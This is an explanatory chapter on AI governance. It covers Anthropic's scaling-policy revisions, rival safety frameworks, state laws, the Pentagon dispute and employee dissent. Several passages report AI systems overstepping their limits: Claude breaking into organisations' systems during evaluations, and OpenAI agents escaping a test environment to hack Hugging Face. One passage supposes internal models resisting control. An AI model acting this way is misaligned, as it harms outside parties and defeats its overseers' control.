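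Anthropic said in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because that reasoning could lead to a race to the bottom. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its rules after consulting governments.

However, the board could amend the policy at any time after consulting the trust, as long as Anthropic published the change before it took effect. The company was promising to follow its rules while they were in force and to announce any changes in advance. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to a British government initiative, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy, and a reader could easily have thought the commitment was more permanent than it was.

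### How the promise changed

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, kept the promise to pause but loosened the testing rules. It allowed up to six months between tests instead of three, and it dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could yet measure such margins reliably. Anthropic also admitted several lapses at the time (Anthropic, 2026). Its latest tests had been three days late, and some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

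In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. That May it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It said that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests, and that a few employees who might steal a model added little to the risks the standard addressed. Some revisions made the policy stricter, such as one that added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. But a company that writes its own rules can change one just before it has to obey it, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change was sensible or merely convenient for the company.

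Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But by then it also included a clause under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would be adding little to the total risk. The 2023 footnote had rejected much the same argument.

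Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. The table compares what Anthropic would have to do if its safeguards were not ready when a model reached the automated research threshold. For 2023, the table uses the next safety level instead.

| Situation | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Stop until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead |
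| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Stop until the safeguards are ready | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| Rivals are close and some are careless, or Anthropic cannot tell | Stop, except in an extreme emergency | No duty to delay |

Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, it said, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. It added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

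In the race model, a leader's pledge to take every precaution could raise or lower the risk, depending on what its rivals did. Anthropic dropped its promise before it had tested how its competitors would respond to a pause.

The two conditions that still require a delay will rarely apply. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no rival is about to catch up. Strong evidence about every rival's safeguards is also hard to get, because companies keep their newest models secret.

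In 2023, a warning from a test was enough to require Anthropic to stop training unless the safeguards were ready. Now a warning requires the company only to publish its reasoning, unless it also knows a good deal about its competitors. If the evidence is unclear, it has no duty to delay. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar problem the night before the Challenger launch, when they had to prove that the rocket would fail.

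The new version does make it harder for Anthropic to use rivals privately as an excuse for going ahead. If it decides to go ahead largely because others are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve. Anthropic must also publish how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to persuade governments to act. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause for any other reason.

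### Critics and defenders of the new version

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises many people relied on in making important decisions. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because it had promised to stop cannot get those years back. Defenders of the change answered that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might do so if others did not make similar commitments. They are right that Anthropic could revise it, but the warning in the 2023 version concerned an imminent global catastrophe, a much narrower condition than competitors having weaker safeguards.

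GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, gives a mixed assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. It also welcomes the new reports, although they rely mostly on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It worries most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

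Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, describes their original goals in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One was to make safeguards urgent, since a company that had declared a model unsafe to train without them would hurry to build them. Anthropic now hopes to get the same effect by publishing a roadmap of safety goals. It grades its own progress on these goals and does not regard them as hard commitments.

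At least one roadmap goal has worked as intended. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set out to build, by January 2027, a method of finding holes in its defences against biological and chemical weapons that would match hundreds of outside testers. It declared success in October 2026. But a company that misses a roadmap goal mainly risks embarrassment, which is weaker pressure than under the original 2023 design, when a company that missed a safeguard could not have trained its next model.

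### Rivals in other companies' policies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own clauses about competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

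This clause is narrower than Anthropic's because OpenAI's rule applies until a careless rival actually appears, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if it knows it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. But "stronger than the other developer's" is a low standard if that developer has hardly any safeguards.

Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest of the three. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and notes that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It has no equivalent of OpenAI's four conditions, so a reader cannot tell how careless competitors would have to be, or how many it would take, before Google DeepMind lowered its own standard.

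In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to help a safety-conscious rival project if it came close to building AGI first. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

In the race model, such a promise held only if breaking it carried a penalty. The charter set no penalty, and it let OpenAI decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and close to success. A company that has spent years and billions of dollars on its own model has a strong incentive to decide that no rival qualifies. In late 2026 OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic and Google.

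### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

In a risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to the unredacted report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

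The announcement came on 10 November, in a document for investors before Anthropic's stock market flotation. Anthropic based its decision on the progress it expected from future models. As Zinner points out, using forecasts makes sense because by the time an acceleration shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic had admitted that it noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders could not check the forecasts, and Anthropic did not specify in the document which models it had in mind.

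The policy did not require training to stop. Anthropic told investors it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. It had released two new models the day before. It did not think the more advanced one met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

METR's work also shows how competition gets in the way of verification. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. The fear is reasonable in a race, but the redactions mean that a competitor deciding whether to match Anthropic's precautions has to rely on METR's conclusions while seeing little of the evidence behind them.

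### Models delayed or withheld in 2026

Companies held models back in 2026. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to vetted organisations, for work such as cybersecurity and biomedical research. But Fable 5.2, which has no such restriction, is a variant of the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The restriction limits who can use the most dangerous abilities, but Anthropic can still sell most of what it has built.

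On 30 November Amodei announced larger delays. Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal use of one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the training delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems.

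Anthropic's postponement is good evidence that a company will accept some delay while its rivals are free to continue, but weaker evidence that checkpoints work. Amodei described it as voluntary and denied that any incident had prompted it. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, so it had so far lost little time on the market by pausing releases.

Investors did not seem to mind the six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although many things can move a share price in a day. A six-week delay is far easier to afford than the open-ended pause Anthropic described in 2023. The company's current policy no longer includes the promise to arrange its finances for such a pause, and by November it had taken on $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, according to Observer. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year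 to September 2027, whether or not Anthropic has a new model to sell.

Competition seems to keep Anthropic from waiting as long as Amodei thinks developers should. He recommends that every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter as long, but may lengthen it later.

A company can also get through a checkpoint faster by testing less. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may be true, but some dangers take time to find even when many tests run at once. If a framework sets no minimum testing period, the company decides how much time is enough while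 its competitors prepare their own releases.

The tests can be dangerous too. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during evaluations. In October it disclosed further unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension interrupted work inside the company, whereas a delayed release may not, but it came only after models had acted on outsiders' systems. Removing live access also makes the tests less realistic, so Anthropic may learn less about how its models behave online.

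### Whether a halt on release stops anything else

A company that withholds a model from customers can keep training and using it. According to METR's investigation, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had released none of them when METR reported in November. Employees who used the most capable of its internal models estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Such estimates are probably too high, but METR also concluded that AI caused most of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress.

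Withholding these models from release protected the public from misuse by customers but did not slow the race between laboratories much, because the laboratories kept using the models to help build their successors. Withholding a model may even shift computing power from serving customers to research, although it also loses customer payments that help fund that research.

Companies differ in how their policies treat training and internal use. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its "high" level of capability, but requires them during development only at the more extreme "critical" level. Google DeepMind reviews large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic's risk reports must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, including any that do large-scale research without human involvement.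 But a report on a model in use does not oblige Anthropic to stop using it.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

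The report relies on what insiders told a journalist, so it cannot show how widespread these fears are. If they are justified, though, keeping the models internal would be a poor compromise, because a model that resists control can do damage from inside the laboratory, where it may have access to the company's code and the training of the next model.

### What the state laws require

Parts of these voluntary frameworks are now law in California and will soon be in New York and Illinois:

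- California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents within 15 days and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. The law also protects whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
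- Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no other state had demanded when the governor signed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California's law requires a large developer to follow its own framework as well as publish it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A written promise to stop training would therefore bind the company for as long as it stayed in the framework. But the company can legally weaken the promise before acting against it, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

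A company can also leave its most ambitious promises out of the document that binds it legally. Anthropic handles its duties under SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised this framework as weaker than the main policy, with no binding rules about internal use. Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticisms by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made, including its support for SB 53 and a delay to Mythos. Those choices count in the company's favour, but they give a regulator nothing to enforce.

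Amodei now wants federal legislation that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But his proposal would hold every American developer to something close to what Anthropic promised for itself in 2023, and Anthropic's board could not vote to release the company from it.

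## Limits on military use: Google's 2018 pledge and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

AI companies also promise not to let their systems be used for certain purposes. These promises are especially hard to keep when the customer is the company's own government, which can offer large contracts and can also punish a refusal, as Anthropic found in 2026.

### Google and Project Maven

The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in 2017 to use software to identify people and vehicles in drone footage, because it had more footage than analysts could watch. Google supplied AI tools under a contract worth at least $9 million. Most Google employees learned of the work only in early 2018.

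That April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. Google replied that the software was for non-offensive purposes and only flagged images for people to review. About a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

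Six days later Pichai published Google's AI principles, which listed applications the company would not pursue. These included weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google said it would continue to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. The promise was voluntary, and Google alone interpreted it. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage is arguably neither a weapon nor forbidden surveillance, so another contract like Maven might not have broken the promise.

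In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. In 2022 it accepted a share of the successor contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

Google deleted the list of forbidden applications on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should therefore work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it doesn't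 rule out weapons.

No law required this change. Google cited competition between countries, but the timing is also consistent with competition between companies. In the previous thirteen months, OpenAI had lifted its ban on military use, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had formed partnerships with defence contractors.

Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to armed forces and intelligence agencies, took over much of the work. It now operates the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence.

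### Anthropic's two limits

Until 2026, Maven relied heavily on Claude. Analysts used it to review satellite images and drone footage, and Claude and other models helped identify possible military targets, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*. Anthropic was therefore willing to do roughly the work that Google's employees had protested.

Anthropic's objections were much narrower than theirs. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms under which the military used Claude allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, because it could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model or switch it off.

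*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different reason for each limit. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent.

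In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered similar wording to be included in every Pentagon AI contract.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on the 26th and pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied Claude was essential to it.

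### The penalties and the replacements

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". This went well beyond cancelling a contract, because it would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude even for unrelated work, such as answering customers' emails.

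OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper, OpenAI obtained at least as many limits as Anthropic had asked for. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater".

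The Pentagon also signed contracts with Google and with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said Maven now ran on models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, and on models whose weights are public, such as Nvidia's (Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). If he is right, Maven is using Google's AI again, after Google's employees forced the company to leave the project.

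Sankar also said that the switch had not disrupted operations, but Palantir has an interest in saying so because it sells the ability to change models. Other accounts suggest that the switch was harder. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's deadline, and the military kept using Claude in that war. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by 10 September. The Pentagon confirmed only in October that it had stopped using Claude, after its own August deadline. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that such tools are "not just plug and play" (MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

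### Two court rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The courts considered largely the same events and reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | A procurement law for the military | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
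| What prompted the penalty | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. In their posts, officials had attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology". On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under-secretaries emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Officials were also discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model in sensitive work, which they would be unlikely to have done if they had feared sabotage.

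The judges in Washington did not find that Anthropic had acted in bad faith either, but the majority held that the statute before them did not require bad faith. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they reasoned that Claude had refused to answer some questions at one agency, and that the government reasonably feared a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought that this law required malice too.

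The disagreement over motive matters for any company that wants to set similar limits. Under Lin's reasoning, the government may stop buying from a supplier but may not punish it for public criticism. The government could exclude a company for the limit itself under the appeals court's reasoning, even if the company says nothing in public. Neither ruling gives a company the right to sell to the military on its own terms.

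The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, but civilian agencies may use it, and so may defence contractors in other work. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. Anthropic's relations with the White House had improved by then, and Trump met Amodei there twice in one week in October.

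### What the two refusals cost and changed

Google gave up little by leaving Maven. The contract was tiny for a company with more than $100 billion in annual revenue, although internal emails suggested it could grow much larger. Google might not have won the $10 billion cloud contract, which the Pentagon later cancelled. The pledge also helped Google keep employees who might otherwise have left. As military contracts grew and competitors accepted them, keeping the pledge became more expensive, and Google dropped it after less than seven years.

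Anthropic faced a much larger loss. It told the court in California that the full set of penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts about working with the company. Both figures come from Anthropic, which was a party to the case, and an injunction blocked most of the penalties from 26 March. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen in the meantime, and Lin answered that this reflected the injunction's protection. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, so it could evidently survive losing the Pentagon's business, but a permanent ban on dealing with every defence contractor would have been harder to withstand.

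Penalties usually serve to make companies keep their promises, but here the government penalised a company for keeping one.

Others did the work that Google refused. After Anthropic's refusal, by contrast, most of the work that moved to its competitors was work that Anthropic had been willing to do. The Pentagon says it does not want to do what Anthropic refused. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military did not want autonomous weapons that operate "without human involvement" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If that is true, the dispute was mainly over who sets the limits on military use.

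Google's refusal probably had some influence on the Pentagon's own rules. A Pentagon advisory board began drafting ethical principles for AI in the months after the protest, and the Pentagon adopted them in 2020. But the Pentagon can also change its principles. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth titled a section on responsible AI "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

Anthropic's refusal may have had a more direct effect. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If that is true, OpenAI won its limits only after Anthropic had made them a public issue. But the Pentagon may have agreed to them readily because it considered these uses illegal or had no plans for them. Google and xAI presumably accepted "any lawful use", as Hegseth's memo required.

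### Who should decide on lawful military use

The strongest argument against Anthropic is democratic. Voters elect the president and Congress and can remove them, but they did not elect Amodei and cannot vote to change his company's ban on a use that the law allows. A military with four AI suppliers might have to follow four private sets of rules. Today's limits may appeal to people who distrust the Pentagon, but another company could use the same power to refuse to help defend an ally because it hopes to sell in the enemy's market. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Department of War, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk).

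A second argument concerns reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses, because commanders then cannot know what the tool will do. According to the Pentagon, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. An officer under attack can't wait for a reply. The appeals court majority in Washington also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

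Refusal can also make things worse. If the most careful company leaves, the military will buy from a less careful one, and the company that left can no longer warn officers about its model's weaknesses or help fix them. Maven continued after Google left. Hostile states will also build military AI systems, possibly with fewer scruples.

Defenders of Anthropic reply that it never had a veto, because the Pentagon could always buy from someone else and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. A supplier that states its conditions before signing is not overruling an elected government, any more than a builder who declines part of a job. The limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised Claude. This convincingly answers the charge that Anthropic seized control of military policy. It is less convincing on Anthropic's reliability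 as a supplier, because the Pentagon had built Claude so deeply into Maven that replacing Claude took months.

The rule "all lawful uses" also gives elected officials less of a role than it seems to. Congress has not updated the law for AI that can combine millions of purchased records, so some uses are lawful only because legislators have not yet considered them. In secret programmes, the executive largely judges for itself what the law allows. The best remedy would be a statute, because it would bind every supplier and the least careful would no longer have an advantage. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. Until Congress acts, the only specific limits are those that companies set, and people can reasonably disagree about whether these are better than none.

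Recent tests support Anthropic's claim that AI is not ready for autonomous weapons, but they also embarrass the company. The evaluation firm Vals AI asked models to mark military targets in satellite photographs of Minab, an Iranian town where a school stands beside a military compound. American missiles had reportedly hit the school on 28 February, killing more than 150 people, most of them schoolchildren. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of its responses, twice the rate of any other company's model, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Since October, Anthropic's rules have barred customers from using Claude to build targeting software. The company called the results "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards.

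Vals did not test the versions that Anthropic supplies to the military, which may behave differently. Still, the results show that a contract term does little by itself. Amodei said in June that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the Minab strike. A company that cannot verify how a customer uses its model depends on the customer's word. The same would be true of OpenAI's limits if OpenAI has no better view of how the military uses its models.

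When one supplier refuses, the work can go to another unless the others refuse too. California could not replace the anaesthesiologists who withdrew from an execution in 2006, because no qualified colleague would step in, but the Pentagon had several AI companies to choose from. If all of them had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had to accept the limits, use public models or force a company to comply. The penalties make companies less likely to refuse together. Anthropic argues that the ruling in Washington leaves American companies open to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). When a government excludes the more careful supplier, it also weakens its own argument that refusal is pointless because someone less careful will take the job.

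## Employees who object and what protects them

Google left Project Maven after thousands of its employees objected together. A developer who is alone in thinking a project unsafe has much less influence, and each of the main options has a cost:

- Object inside the company. Managers may ignore the objection and hold it against whoever made it.
- Refuse the work. A colleague can usually take over, and the company may dismiss the objector.
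- Resign. The employee gives up a salary, some shares and any say in what the company does next.
- Tell the authorities. The law protects some reports but not others. Roger Boisjoly's career at Thiokol was over within months of his evidence about the Challenger launch.
- Tell the public. This can put the most pressure on a company, but it usually has the least legal protection.

AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. These shares can be worth more than the salary. If an engineer is granted $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years and she leaves after 18 months, she keeps $750,000 and gives up $1.25 million. She loses the same amount if the company dismisses her at that point for objecting.

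Two kinds of contract can limit what she says afterwards. A confidentiality agreement forbids her to reveal the company's secrets. A non-disparagement agreement forbids her to criticise the company, even if everything she says is already public.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In 2024, employees who left OpenAI could lose shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left that April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares because he would not sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements. While they were in force, outsiders could not tell whether former employees stayed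 silent because they had no complaints or because they were afraid of losing their shares.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control AI much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left, including two whom OpenAI had reportedly fired over alleged leaks. Leike later joined Anthropic, where he could continue his research, but his departure left OpenAI with one fewer senior person to object to its decisions.

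In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks the employees feared were not yet illegal.

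The signers asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Companies would find this last request the hardest to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed, and competitors could read whatever the employee revealed.

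### What staff did together in 2023 and 2026

OpenAI's staff had already shown how much power they had when they acted together. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because its members believed he had misled them. He returned within days, after about 95% of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, unless the board reinstated him and resigned.

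The threat was credible because the staff would have been very hard to replace and had somewhere else to go. Those who owned shares also had a financial reason to keep the company together. But the staff used their power to overrule the board, the only body that could dismiss Altman. Transformer notes that Kokotajlo, Leike and two other employees known for their safety concerns appear not to have signed, although Leike called on the board to resign. The revolt is strong evidence that staff can force a company to change course, but not that they would do so to make it more careful.

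The largest joint statement about safety by AI company staff, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies soon signed the statement. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

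They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the text, an early count by company compares the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
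| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The signers said they wanted governments involved because competition put every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Experts Nolan interviewed said the companies wanted a neutral body that could verify a slowdown and hold them all to the same rules. One signer from OpenAI, Geoff Penington, mentioned antitrust law, which can make it illegal for competitors to agree among themselves to hold back a product. Many signers did not want a pause at that point, so they had no reason to demand one from their employers.

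These are good reasons to want an international agreement, but they don't explain why staff couldn't also ask their own companies for something smaller. Altman said that the Hugging Face hack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company can evidently stop for a while without waiting for China. Staff could have asked, for example, for a minimum testing period or a promise to pause again after the next serious incident.

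Signing also carried less risk than most forms of protest. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called it "softpedaling". Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, according to a launch-day copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Some may have feared for their careers, while others may only have wanted to avoid attention.

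The 2023 letter contained a threat to leave and a demand that OpenAI could meet within days, but the 2026 statement had neither. A threat to leave may also be less effective now that AI writes most of the companies' code.

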